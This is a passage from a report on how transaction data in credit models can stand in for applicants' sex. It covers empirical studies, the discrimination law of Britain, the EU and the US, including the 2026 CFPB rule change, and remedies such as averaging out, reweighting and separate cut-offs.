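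The same data helped one group and removed another's advantage, so a single figure for "fairness" would have hidden both changes. Information about repayment in the transactions seems to have mattered more than clues to the borrower's sex, which fits poorly with the idea that transaction data mainly harm women by revealing their sex.

Lee and Yang (2024), in *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, studied when new data help women. They used records from a conglomerate in Asia and Africa that owns a credit card company and a supermarket chain, which let them match 30,005 cardholders' repayments with their shopping. Women made up 14% of the sample and defaulted somewhat more often than men (9.7% against 8.0%).

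Lee and Yang compare how accurately a model predicts default for men and women, not how often it accepts them. A model trained on income, employment, dependants and credit scores predicted default with an AUC of 0.675 among men and 0.660 among women, a gap of 0.0156. They then added spending data from 410 product categories, one at a time, and recalculated the gap. It narrowed for about half of the categories and widened for about a quarter.

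The changes ranged from −142% to +70% of an original accuracy gap of only 0.0156. At the extremes, bar soap left the model more accurate for women by about 0.007, and frozen nuggets and breaded meats left it more accurate for men by about 0.027. A lender would hardly notice either difference, and neither measures how many women would get a card.

The explanation is more useful than the range. Lee and Yang found that two properties of a category mattered together. One is how well it reveals the customer's gender, measured by how much it improves a model that predicts gender. The other is whether spending in the category is more closely linked to default among men or among women. Feminine hygiene products and canned meat were about equally good at revealing gender, but the first widened the gap and the second narrowed it. Across the 410 categories, their estimate is

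change in gap = 0.0004 + 0.105 × *S* + 0.005 × *G* + 2.665 × *S* × *G*

where *G* is the improvement in predicting gender and *S* is the strength of the link with default among men minus its strength among women. Take a category with an *S* of 0.02. If it reveals nothing about gender, it widens the gap by 0.0025. If it raises the AUC for gender by 0.05, it widens the gap by 0.0054, more than twice as much. With an *S* of −0.02 and the same power to reveal gender, the gap narrows by 0.0041. A proxy for gender therefore amplifies whatever difference exists in how informative the data are about each sex. It lets a blind model learn one rule for women and another for men.

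Some of the apparent advantage for women is probably noise. Lee and Yang measured each category's link with default by the strongest correlation within it. A product unrelated to default would still show an average correlation, ignoring sign, of about 0.012 among the 4,178 women and 0.005 among the 25,827 men, so chance alone would make many categories look more informative about women. A bank would also add all its transaction data at once, rather than one product category at a time, so the study is more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting what a lender will find.

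### Lone parents, young parents and other combinations

A comparison of all women with all men can look fine even when a smaller group does badly. Kim and colleagues tested combinations of characteristics in the Spanish data using the average odds difference. This measure takes the gap in acceptance rates between a group and its comparison group, separately for borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted, and averages the two gaps. A value of −10 points means that the group's acceptance rate was, on average, 10 percentage points lower.

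| Comparison | Average odds difference | Borrowers in the first group |
|---|---|---|
| One or two children, compared with none | −0.4 | 48,575 |
| The same, among married people | +7.6 | 21,323 |
| The same, among single people | −6.5 | 15,575 |
| The same, among under-25s | −14.0 | 1,431 |
| Three or more children, compared with none, among women | −6.2 | 2,982 |
| The same, among men | −0.1 | 2,652 |
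| Married under-25s, compared with older married people | −15.1 | 583 |

Having one or two children seems to make a difference only when married and single people are tested separately. The model favoured married people with children over married people without, and did the opposite for single people. This roughly matches their repayment rates. Among married borrowers, 68% of those with one or two children repaid, compared with 62% of those with none. Among single borrowers, the figures were 59% and 65%. But the measure compares only borrowers who repaid, so a single mother who repaid was still less likely to be approved than a childless single woman who repaid.

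Large families counted against women but not men. The car loan study's separate models for women and men showed the same pattern. These are only two studies, with different lenders, and women with several children were a small group in both. But a lender that tests the effects of sex and children separately would miss this pattern.

The findings on lone parents need more caution. Lone parents did worse than other borrowers by 6.3 points among women and 7.4 among men, but Kim and colleagues give an overall figure of only 2.6. The overall figure should be close to the other two, so at least one of the three is probably wrong.

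The "single parents" label is doubtful too, because the paper's counts show that the group is exactly the borrowers whose marital status was single and who had children. It excludes all the divorced parents, of whom there were more than 11,000, and would count an unmarried couple living with their children as two single parents. That would explain why 45% of the group were men, when most parents who raise children alone are women. The results probably describe unmarried parents better than lone parents.

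The researchers removed the number of children, but the lender's data also included income per person and loan amount per person. If these features stayed in the model, as the researchers' feature selection method suggests, the model still had indirect information about household size.

Leaving sex out can also affect some women much more than others. When Andreeva and Matuszyk fitted separate models for each sex, divorce multiplied the odds of default by about 3 for women and by more than 10 for men. Their single model without sex multiplied everyone's odds by about 6, so it overstated how much divorce raised a woman's risk. Adding sex as a variable would not have fixed this, because it lowers every woman's score by the same amount. In the model that included it, divorce still multiplied the odds by about 7. Divorced and widowed borrowers in these data were more often women, and women tended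 to have lower incomes, so the people most exposed to the error were already among the less well off.

Groups shrink quickly when testers combine attributes. Only 36 of the 129,457 Spanish borrowers were under 25 with three or more children, so the test set, which held 30% of the loans, would have contained about eleven of them. Kim and colleagues report a gap of 14.4 points for that group, but a couple of different decisions could have moved it by that much. The gap of 14.0 points for young parents with one or two children is much more reliable because it is based on more than 400 people in the test set. A lender should decide which combinations to test before it looks at the results, and should publish the number of people in each, because if it tests enough small groups, some will show a large gap by chance.

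## When the law treats a proxy as discrimination

The models in the Spanish study accepted women with three or more children less often than women with none. Whether using such a model is illegal depends partly on the country, because some laws protect married people but not parents and others do the reverse. It also depends on how closely the feature behind the gap matches the protected attribute, and on whether the lender can justify using it. In the United States, the lender's intentions have mattered much more since July 2026.

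### Which attributes each law covers

| Attribute | Great Britain, Equality Act | EU directives | US, Equal Credit Opportunity Act | US, Fair Housing Act (housing loans only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pregnancy | Yes, and for 26 weeks after the birth | Yes, as part of sex | Partly | Yes |
| Having children | No | No | No | Yes, if under 18 |
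| Public assistance income | No | No | Yes | No |

Marriage is one of the nine protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. But section 28 excludes it from the part of the Act that covers services, including lending. A British lender may therefore treat single applicants worse than married ones, unless this puts women or another protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Parenthood and benefit income are not protected characteristics.

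Directive 2004/113, the EU law on sex discrimination in services, counts treating women worse because of pregnancy or maternity as direct sex discrimination. It doesn't cover marital or family status, but national laws can. Ireland's Equal Status Acts protect both, and family status there includes being a parent of a child under 18, so the same credit model could be lawful in one EU country and unlawful in another.

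The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, may narrow these differences. Under Article 6, the conditions for getting consumer credit may not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 21 lists sex, birth, property, age and many other grounds, but not marriage or parenthood. The list is open-ended, so a parent could argue that it covers family status. Article 6 also lets lenders offer different conditions when objective criteria justify them, and it is too new for courts to have settled how this fits with the ban on discrimination.

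The directive also bars lenders from using special categories of data, such as health data, to assess creditworthiness. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that data can fall into these categories even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, so a payment to a maternity clinic may well count as health data.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating based on marital status or income from public assistance, but not based on parenthood itself. Regulation B gives some protection to people who might have children by barring lenders from using statistics about how likely any group is to bear or raise children, or assuming that the group's members will lose income as a result. A model could not lawfully give lower scores to women in their late twenties because many will soon have babies.

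The Fair Housing Act applies to loans for buying, building or repairing a home and to loans secured on one. It protects "familial status", which covers people who live with their children under 18 and anyone who is pregnant. A mother who applies for a mortgage therefore has a protection that she lacks when she applies for a credit card. Some states fill this gap. New York's human rights law, for example, bars discrimination based on familial status in all credit.

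### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. When the attribute is sex, a lender generally cannot defend the treatment by showing that it was profitable or statistically accurate.

Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage. The lender can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The British Act instead requires a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", but British courts ask much the same questions.

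Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has been in their job for less than two years, and this excludes more women than men because many women have recently returned to work after having children. Lending only to people who can repay is a legitimate aim, and regulators require lenders to check affordability. The rule is appropriate if short job tenure really does predict missed payments among the lender's customers. It is unnecessary if a less harmful rule would work about as well. If a six-month limit predicted default almost as accurately, the two-year limit would probably be unlawful. Saving money does not by itself justify such a rule.

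An applicant has to show that a credit model puts their group at a disadvantage before the lender has to prove that the model is justified. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test much less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could use statistics to show the disadvantage without explaining it. This makes it easier to challenge a credit model whose workings are obscure. Women who are refused more often because of a feature don't need to know why it is linked to sex, but they do need figures on who was refused, which normally only the lender has.

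Since 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act has also let people outside the protected group claim if the same rule puts them at substantially the same disadvantage. If a model penalises signs of childcare in a way that disadvantages women, a father raising his children alone may be able to claim too.

### Criteria that amount to sex

Sometimes a criterion matches sex so closely that using it is direct discrimination, even if it never mentions sex. The lender is then not allowed to justify using it.

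The best-known British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that this was direct discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman. It didn't matter that the council only wanted to help people on low incomes.

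In *Dekker* (1990), the EU Court reached a similar result for pregnancy. A Dutch training centre's selection committee had preferred a pregnant candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The Court held that this was direct discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, and that the cost could not justify it. By the same reasoning, a lender that marked down applicants for being pregnant would be discriminating directly, even if it had good evidence that pregnant borrowers missed more payments.

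A looser connection is usually not enough. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company asked a car loan applicant for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The company did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The EU Court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination on that ground.

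Motive can also turn a neutral practice into direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters on poles six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The EU Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin, such as a belief that Roma customers tamper with meters. A lender that added a feature because it believed women were bad with money would be in a similar position.

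Credit models built on transaction data fall between these cases. No single feature matches sex as exactly as the pension age did in *James*, but together the features may predict sex with an AUC of 0.9. One could argue that a model that in effect infers someone is a man and lowers his score for it treats him worse because of his sex. But a score built from dozens of weak predictors also marks down some women who spend like men, so the match is far from exact. British and EU judges would probably treat this as possible indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify, but they do not seem to have considered the question yet.

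### Judging people by statistics about their group

Directive 2004/113 let insurers keep charging men and women different prices if reliable data showed that their average risks differed. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court struck down this exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance and aimed at equal prices, so an exemption with no end date contradicted its purpose. Lenders never had such an exemption, so they cannot justify using sex as an input to a credit model by showing that the statistics are accurate.

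The ruling left open what insurers could do with features that correlate with sex. The European Commission addressed this in later guidelines. Insurers may still use such a feature if it is a risk factor in its own right. In the Commission's example, engine size can affect the price of car insurance even if men tend to drive cars with larger engines. Insurers may not use a driver's height or weight, presumably because it would mainly indicate the driver's sex. This is close to Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy, under which a feature is suspect if it loses its predictive power once sex is added to the model. The guidelines aren't binding, and they concern insurance, but they are probably the best indication of how EU law would treat the same problem in lending.

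In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that a credit company had discriminated against a man by refusing him credit for an online purchase. The company scored people by sex, age, first language and place of residence. It did not look at his income, and he had no record of missed payments. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. The tribunal ordered the company to stop discriminating, under threat of a €100,000 fine.

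The Finnish case is weaker evidence about models that leave out sex, because this company used sex openly. The tribunal's objection to judging an applicant by how other people had paid could apply more widely, since every credit model does that to some extent. But transaction data, unlike a postcode or a first language, describe how the applicant runs their own account. The decision is also not binding outside Finland.

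The EU AI Act does not change these definitions of discrimination. It will require developers of credit scoring systems to look for bias, and lenders to assess how the systems affect people's rights. Both duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### The 2026 change in American law

For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised an effects test. A lender could break the law without intending to if a practice disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed the test, effective 21 July. A neutral criterion is now unlawful under Regulation B only if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

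Much therefore depends on what counts as intention. The case usually cited in American discrimination law is *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), about a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans, over 98% of whom were men, priority for state jobs. The Supreme Court upheld the law. Legislators must have known that it would hurt women, but the Court held that discrimination was intentional only if they chose the law at least partly because of that effect, not merely in spite of it.

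If courts apply the same standard to credit, a lender may be able to keep a feature after a test shows that the feature stands in for sex, as long as its reason for doing so is to predict default. A lender that deleted the sex column and then searched for features to replace it would face much more legal risk. Its development records would probably be the best evidence against it.

The rule leaves some questions about testing unanswered. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still infer applicants' attributes to check their own compliance. Others asked it to state that statistical gaps alone don't prove intentional discrimination. The agency declined both requests and left the courts to decide what evidence is enough.

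The rule also limits special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders help disadvantaged groups by offering loans to people who would otherwise not get them. For-profit lenders may no longer use sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. They may use marital status or public assistance income only if they have evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused because of that characteristic.

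### The arguments for and against the effects test

The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on certain grounds. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court found an effects test in the Fair Housing Act largely because that law also makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that refers to a result instead of a motive and does not appear in the credit law.

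The agency also compares the exceptions in the two laws. The Fair Housing Act lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, sex and the other protected attributes. It reasons that appraisers would not need this exception if the Act banned only intentional discrimination, so Congress must have thought that the Act covered effects too. The exceptions in the credit law, such as the one that lets lenders use age in a scoring system, excuse only the open use of a protected attribute, so they do not support the same inference.

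The CFPB also objects to the effects test on policy grounds. It argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race and sex when they design their rules, which may be unconstitutional, and discourages them from trying new methods, including AI models that could expand access to credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments came from individuals, and a majority opposed the change. Consumer groups pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in 1971 when it created the effects test for employment, and that Congress used it again in the credit law a few years later. According to a 1976 Senate report, courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents also cite the Act's punitive damages rules, which depend partly on how far a violation was intentional and so seem to assume that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies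 that the rules could be referring to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

Challenging the rule in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the credit law to intentional discrimination. Bills fail for many reasons, so these rejections are limited evidence of what Congress intended.

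*Inclusive Communities* itself is probably the strongest point against the CFPB. In that case, the Supreme Court found an effects test in two sections of the Fair Housing Act. The section that covers home loans lacks the phrase "otherwise make unavailable" and bans discrimination "because of" the protected attributes, in wording much like the credit law's. The CFPB responds that the Court explained this part of its decision only briefly and that nearby provisions of the housing law supply what the section lacks. That reading is reasonable, but it requires "discriminate" to mean different things in two laws that both apply to mortgages.

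Lower court rulings offer little support to either side. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis, that the credit law includes an effects test, and two have assumed that it does without deciding the question. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two judgments that found such a test, on other grounds.

### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, test credit models for discrimination and say lenders are already buying less of their work. Besides the arguments about the Act's meaning, the plaintiffs object to the 32-day comment period, which ran over Thanksgiving, and to the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. They also argue that Russell Vought, the acting director who signed the rule, did not hold the post lawfully.

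According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. The article suggests the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB on the effects test.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on 29 October, in a federal court in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer, the suit also challenges the new limits on special purpose credit programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. No ruling had been reported in either case by early December.

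A lender could still face an effects claim in court, because judges now decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. But the Act gives a defence to lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This defence should cover much of what lenders do while the rule is in force, though not loans they made before July 2026.

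### Housing law and the states

The effects test remains part of the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court interpreted the Act to include it. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its regulations on the test and leave the details to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The department does not appear to have adopted the proposal yet. If it does, mortgage applicants could still sue over unequal effects, but lenders would have less guidance on how courts will judge those claims.

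Many states have their own effects tests, so *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises lenders not to abandon testing for unequal effects. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (NFHA, 2026).

New Jersey's detailed rules on unequal effects, adopted in December 2025, cover lending. A lender whose policy harms a protected group more than others must show that the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose, and it can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose. But the presidential order that led to the CFPB's rule also told the US Attorney General to consider whether federal law or the Constitution overrides state laws that impose liability for unequal effects. If courts ruled that either does, lenders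 in New Jersey would face only the federal tests.

### Child benefit, gambling and purchase timing

The table applies these tests to three features from the earlier sections. It assumes that each feature lowers the scores of the group named in the first column.

| Feature and group that loses | Britain and the EU | US credit law | US housing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate column for child benefit (women) | Probably indirect discrimination, and hard to justify | Banned as a variable if it counts as public assistance | Banned if it is used to penalise families with children; otherwise effects test |
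| Gambling spend (men) | Possibly indirect discrimination, but largely justifiable | Lawful unless the lender chose it to disadvantage men | Effects test; business reason likely |
| Purchase timing (women or men) | Depends on the measured gap and the gain in accuracy | Lawful without intent | Effects test; business reason uncertain |

Child benefit is the proxy most like the pension age in *James*. When a couple who live together make competing claims, British social security law generally gives priority to the mother, so the rules partly depend on sex. But couples can choose which parent claims, and in the UK data 5% of recipients were men. A father can receive child benefit, whereas Mr James, at 61, could not qualify under the pension age for women. A claim of indirect discrimination is therefore more likely to succeed than one of direct discrimination.

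The disadvantage would be easy to show if the column had a large weight. If a lender refused everyone with the child label, women in the UK data would be 0.56 times as likely as men to pass. Real models use the label only to adjust a score, so the gap would be smaller, but women would still be less likely to pass.

The lender would then have to show that it needs a separate column, which would be difficult because it could count the payments as income and the nursery fees as spending without giving weight to the source. The lender's position is worse in the first six months after a birth. A model that lowered a woman's score because child benefit had just started to arrive might be treating her unfavourably because she had given birth. The Equality Act bans such treatment and allows no justification for it.

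American law is stricter about this feature, even though the United States has no equivalent payment. The official commentary on Regulation B defines public assistance as any government programme that provides a continuing, periodic income supplement, whether people qualify by need or by entitlement. A monthly child benefit would fit that definition, as do food stamps and cash welfare for families, which an American lender would see in transaction data. A credit scoring system may not use any protected attribute except age as a variable, so including such income as one is unlawful whatever the lender intends. The 2026 rule left this ban in place.

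Men were nearly 13 percentage points less likely than women to pass Salad Money's gambling check. Their pass rate was 83% of women's, just above the four-fifths threshold in the American hiring guidelines. British and EU courts have no fixed threshold, and a gap of that size could be enough for a discrimination claim.

A lender can defend its use of gambling data by pointing to gambling's link to money trouble, but it should be able to show that link in its own loans, because the Swedish study found no link between default and the total amount gambled.

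The size of the weight also matters. The invented lender's blind model gives gambling a weight of 3.2 points. The 2 points that reflect gambling's own risk are easy to defend. The other 1.2 come from the effect of being a man, and since the lender may not use sex directly, it is hard to see how using it indirectly could be necessary. An applicant's lawyer could find the 1.2 points by comparing gambling's weight in models with and without sex. Under the new American rule, all 3.2 points would probably be lawful unless the lender had chosen gambling in order to turn men away.

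Purchase timing is the hardest proxy to judge in advance. The measures of routine were weak inputs to the UK sex predictor, so a measure such as burstiness may not put either sex at a real disadvantage. If a lender finds that it does, the lender will need evidence that the measure improves default prediction, though under *Essop* nobody has to explain why the disadvantage arises. An applicant could also point to the corrected burstiness formula as a less harmful alternative.

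The answer could be different for the regularity of spending on children and school. That column mostly separates people who pay for a child from people who don't, and British employment tribunals accept without proof that women carry more of the burden of childcare. An American mortgage lender would have to consider families with children as well as women, since the Fair Housing Act protects both.

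## Choosing a remedy and counting its cost

A lender whose credit model relies on a stand-in for sex can change the training data, the training method or how it uses the finished scores to make decisions. Each remedy reduces accuracy, denies loans to some people who would otherwise have received them, or creates legal risk. Some also require the lender to use the applicant's sex when making a decision, which British, EU and American law generally forbids.

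The choice of remedy should depend on the test results. A high AUC for predicting sex is by itself a poor reason to change a credit model, because the model may not rely on the information that reveals sex.

### Removing features

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders deal with discrimination. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender deletes one feature, retrains the model, checks whether the gap between groups has narrowed, then restores the feature and tries the next. The lender needs applicants' sex only to measure the gap. One engineer said the method no longer works, and others doubted that it suits complex models, where the remaining features can replace whichever one the lender drops.

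Removing features works best for a lender like the invented Lender B, where a short list of payments contains most of the information about sex. The accuracy lost depends on how much those payments help to predict default. At the Spanish lender that Kim and colleagues studied, deleting all the bank transactions would lower the AUC for default by 0.07. Deleting only child benefit would presumably lower it far less, but a lender would need to retrain its own model to find out.

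The input accountability test, which Hurlin and colleagues summarise, is a stricter way to choose which features to delete. The tester predicts default from one feature at a time and deletes the feature if the prediction errors correlate with the protected attribute. At the invented lender, gambling would fail because men default more often than their gambling explains. Almost every other feature would fail for the same reason, so a lender whose male and female borrowers differ in risk could be left with very little data.

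Hurlin and colleagues propose keeping the model as it is and giving every applicant the same value for one feature. Since the lender doesn't retrain the model, no other feature can take over that one's role. In their German loan data, doing this for one feature could be enough for a model to pass their fairness test, with little loss of accuracy. Some of the features responsible for the gap were only weakly correlated with gender or default, so a tester who looked only for strong correlations would have missed them. But the German sample is small enough that a gap of several points can pass the test. The method also leaves every other weight unchanged, including any part that reflects sex.

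### Training with sex, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that keeps a feature but removes the part of its weight that comes from sex. The lender trains the model with the sex column, then ignores the weight on sex when it scores applicants. Researchers in insurance have a more general version, called discrimination-free pricing, which also works for models that have no simple weights. A lender could apply it in three steps:

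1. Train a model to predict default from past loans, with sex as one of the inputs.
2. Score each applicant twice, once as a man and once as a woman, whatever their actual sex.
3. Average the two scores, using the same proportions for everyone, such as the shares of men and women among past borrowers.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, show how this differs from a blind model. For an applicant with features *x*, the two scores are

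blind score = P(man | *x*) × risk as a man + P(woman | *x*) × risk as a woman

averaged score = P(man) × risk as a man + P(woman) × risk as a woman

P(man | *x*) is the share of men among people with features *x*. P(man) is the share of men overall. It is the same for every applicant, so it gives no information about any individual applicant.

At the invented lender, 20% of applicants gamble and 36% are men. A non-gambler's averaged score is 0.36 × 14% + 0.64 × 10% = 11.44%. A gambler's is 0.36 × 16% + 0.64 × 12% = 13.44%. The weight on gambling therefore falls from 3.2 points back to 2. The table compares four models for this lender. The typical error is the root mean square difference between applicants' scores and their actual risks.

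| Model | Non-gambler's score | Gambler's score | Average man's score minus average woman's | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex used openly | 10% (woman), 14% (man) | 12% (woman), 16% (man) | 4.42 points | 0 |
| Blind | 11.20% | 14.40% | 0.67 points | 1.86 points |
| Sex averaged out | 11.44% | 13.44% | 0.42 points | 1.92 points |
| Gambling deleted | 11.84% | 11.84% | 0 | 2.26 points |

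Averaging out makes the scores slightly less accurate than the blind model's, because guessing an applicant's sex helps to predict default. Deleting the gambling data adds more than six times as much error as averaging out does. Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method keeps accuracy that banning contentious variables outright would lose rests on this comparison.

Women who gamble benefit most, since the model now overstates their risk by 1.44 points instead of 2.4. Women who don't gamble are slightly worse off, because the model's overestimate of their risk rises from 1.2 points to 1.44. At a cut-off of 12% no decision would change, but at 14% the lender would start accepting gamblers.

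Averaging can shift the overall level of the scores if a feature affects men and women differently. Suppose gambling added 5 points to a man's risk and 2 to a woman's. The true default rate would be 12.20%, but the averaged scores would have a mean of 12.06%, so the lender would expect about 14 too few defaults per 10,000 loans. The lender could correct this by using 39% men in the average instead of 36%.

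The method is also less reliable for features that few people of one sex have. In the UK data, only about 5% of the applicants with the child benefit label were men, so a model has little data on how men with that label repay. A lender that wants to average out sex should probably remove such features first.

Lenders also need sex labels for training, though not for every borrower. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that predicts both the outcome for each sex and the sex of people whose label is missing. On synthetic insurance data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with full information and far more accurate than one trained only on the labelled records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with firms that hold the attribute only in a form altered to protect privacy. Wrong labels weaken the remedy, as they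 weaken the test, by leaving part of the effect of sex in the weight the model gives to gambling.

### Why a gap remains

A third of the invented lender's male applicants gamble, compared with an eighth of the women. Gambling adds 2 points to anyone's risk, so after the lender has averaged out sex, the average man still scores 2 × (1/3 − 1/8) ≈ 0.42 points higher than the average woman. The blind model adds 3.2 points for gambling instead of 2, which widens the gap to 0.67. If the lender uses sex openly, it also adds 4 points for being a man, and the gap is 4.42.

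The remaining 0.42 points reflect a difference in conduct that affects repayment, so removing them means giving gambling less weight than its risk warrants. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) examines the same conflict in general terms. It applies three common group fairness criteria to a model in which the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction, and calls the results puzzling.

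*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from France's banking and insurance supervisor, concludes that French and EU law do not currently require equal outcomes across groups in finance, though a lender can still choose to aim for them. The paper suggests asking whether a difference in outcomes reflects risk that the lender means to take into account or past disadvantage that it should not reproduce. A lender might suspect past disadvantage if, for example, its staff had once given women smaller loans on worse terms, because those terms could have affected who defaulted.

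### Reweighting past loans

Reweighting changes how much each past loan counts in training. The usual weight for a loan to a member of a given group with a given outcome is

weight = (share of borrowers in the group × share with the outcome) ÷ share with both

At the invented lender, 14.67% of men, 10.25% of women and 11.84% of all borrowers default. A loan to a man who defaulted therefore gets a weight of 0.81, and a loan to a woman who defaulted gets 1.16. Repaid loans get weights of 1.03 for men and 0.98 for women. In the weighted data, men and women default equally often, so using a feature as a proxy for sex does little to improve predictions.

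A blind model trained on these weighted loans would score non-gamblers at 11.47% and gamblers at 13.30%. Gambling would add 1.83 points to the score, slightly less than its true effect of 2, because reweighting also cancels the part of men's higher default rate that comes from their gambling. The lender needs sex labels for past loans but not for new applicants.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured how much a fairness remedy reduced accuracy on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression without sensitive attributes had an AUC of 0.734, and the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate was 0.67 times that of the others. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85, above the American four-fifths threshold, and lowered the AUC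 by 0.011.

That is little to give up for such a large change, but the group in the study was defined by ethnicity and social position, not sex. The result also comes from a single lender, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Where women repay better than men, as in the European car loan data, reweighting would probably reduce women's lead in acceptance by refusing some applicants who are more likely to repay.

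### Penalising scores that reveal sex

Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, that tries to predict each borrower's sex from the credit score. The training procedure adjusts the credit model to minimise

error in predicting default − λ × adversary's error in predicting sex

The lender chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Raising it makes the credit model's scores less informative about sex but also less accurate. Like reweighting, the method needs data on sex only during training.

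At the invented lender, any weight on gambling lets the adversary predict sex with an AUC of 0.60, so a large enough λ would push that weight to zero. This has the same effect as deleting the feature, and it removes the 2 points that reflect gambling's own risk along with the 1.2 points that came from sex. A variant that trains the adversary separately on borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted allows scores to differ between the sexes to the extent that their repayment does.

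One engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues said that an adversarial method had reduced gaps far more than dropping features had. In Alcarva's study, adversarial training raised the acceptance ratio to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765. If the baseline was the neural network, AUC fell by 2.7 points, more than twice the drop from reweighting. The drop can be much larger on small samples, as it was for the three fairness methods that Popoola and Sheppard tried on German loans.

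Popoola and Sheppard propose a different penalty, which applies when the model's explanations differ between similar men and women, and they report only a modest loss of accuracy. This penalty would not help the invented lender, because its model's explanations already match for men and women who gamble.

### Separate cut-offs and separate models

These remedies use the applicant's sex at the time of the decision. The evidence for them comes mainly from *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide from CGAP, a financial inclusion partnership based at the World Bank. The guide uses 15,138 buy-now-pay-later loans that the South African bank TymeBank had already granted, 68% of them to women. Of the loans to women, 6.4% went bad, compared with 8.1% of the loans to men.

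Caire and Fernandez Vidal simulated a stricter lender that would let only 5% of its loans go bad. The table shows whom it would have approved. The last column applies each approval rate to the bank's mix of women and men, because the guide's totals don't quite match its percentages.

| Strategy | Women approved | Men approved | Women's loans that went bad | Men's loans that went bad | Approved per 1,000 |
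|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model, one cut-off | 78.6% | 78.9% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 787 |
| Sex as a variable, one cut-off | 84.6% | 75.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 816 |
| Blind model, separate cut-offs | 88.5% | 68.7% | 5% | 5% | 821 |
| Separate models | 89.6% | 69.7% | 5% | 5% | 832 |

With separate cut-offs for women and men, about 67 more women and 33 fewer men per 1,000 would get loans. About one in ten of the extra loans to women would go bad, compared with about one in six of the loans men would lose, so the lender would be replacing riskier loans with safer ones.

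This does not always happen when a lender sets cut-offs to equalise the average share of bad loans. In a simpler invented example in the same guide, a 4% limit lets the lender accept women who score above 20 and men who score above 60. The lowest-scoring women it accepts have a bad-loan rate of 8%, while it refuses men whose rate is 6%. Adding sex to the model and using one cut-off avoids this, because the lender then accepts everyone below the same predicted risk.

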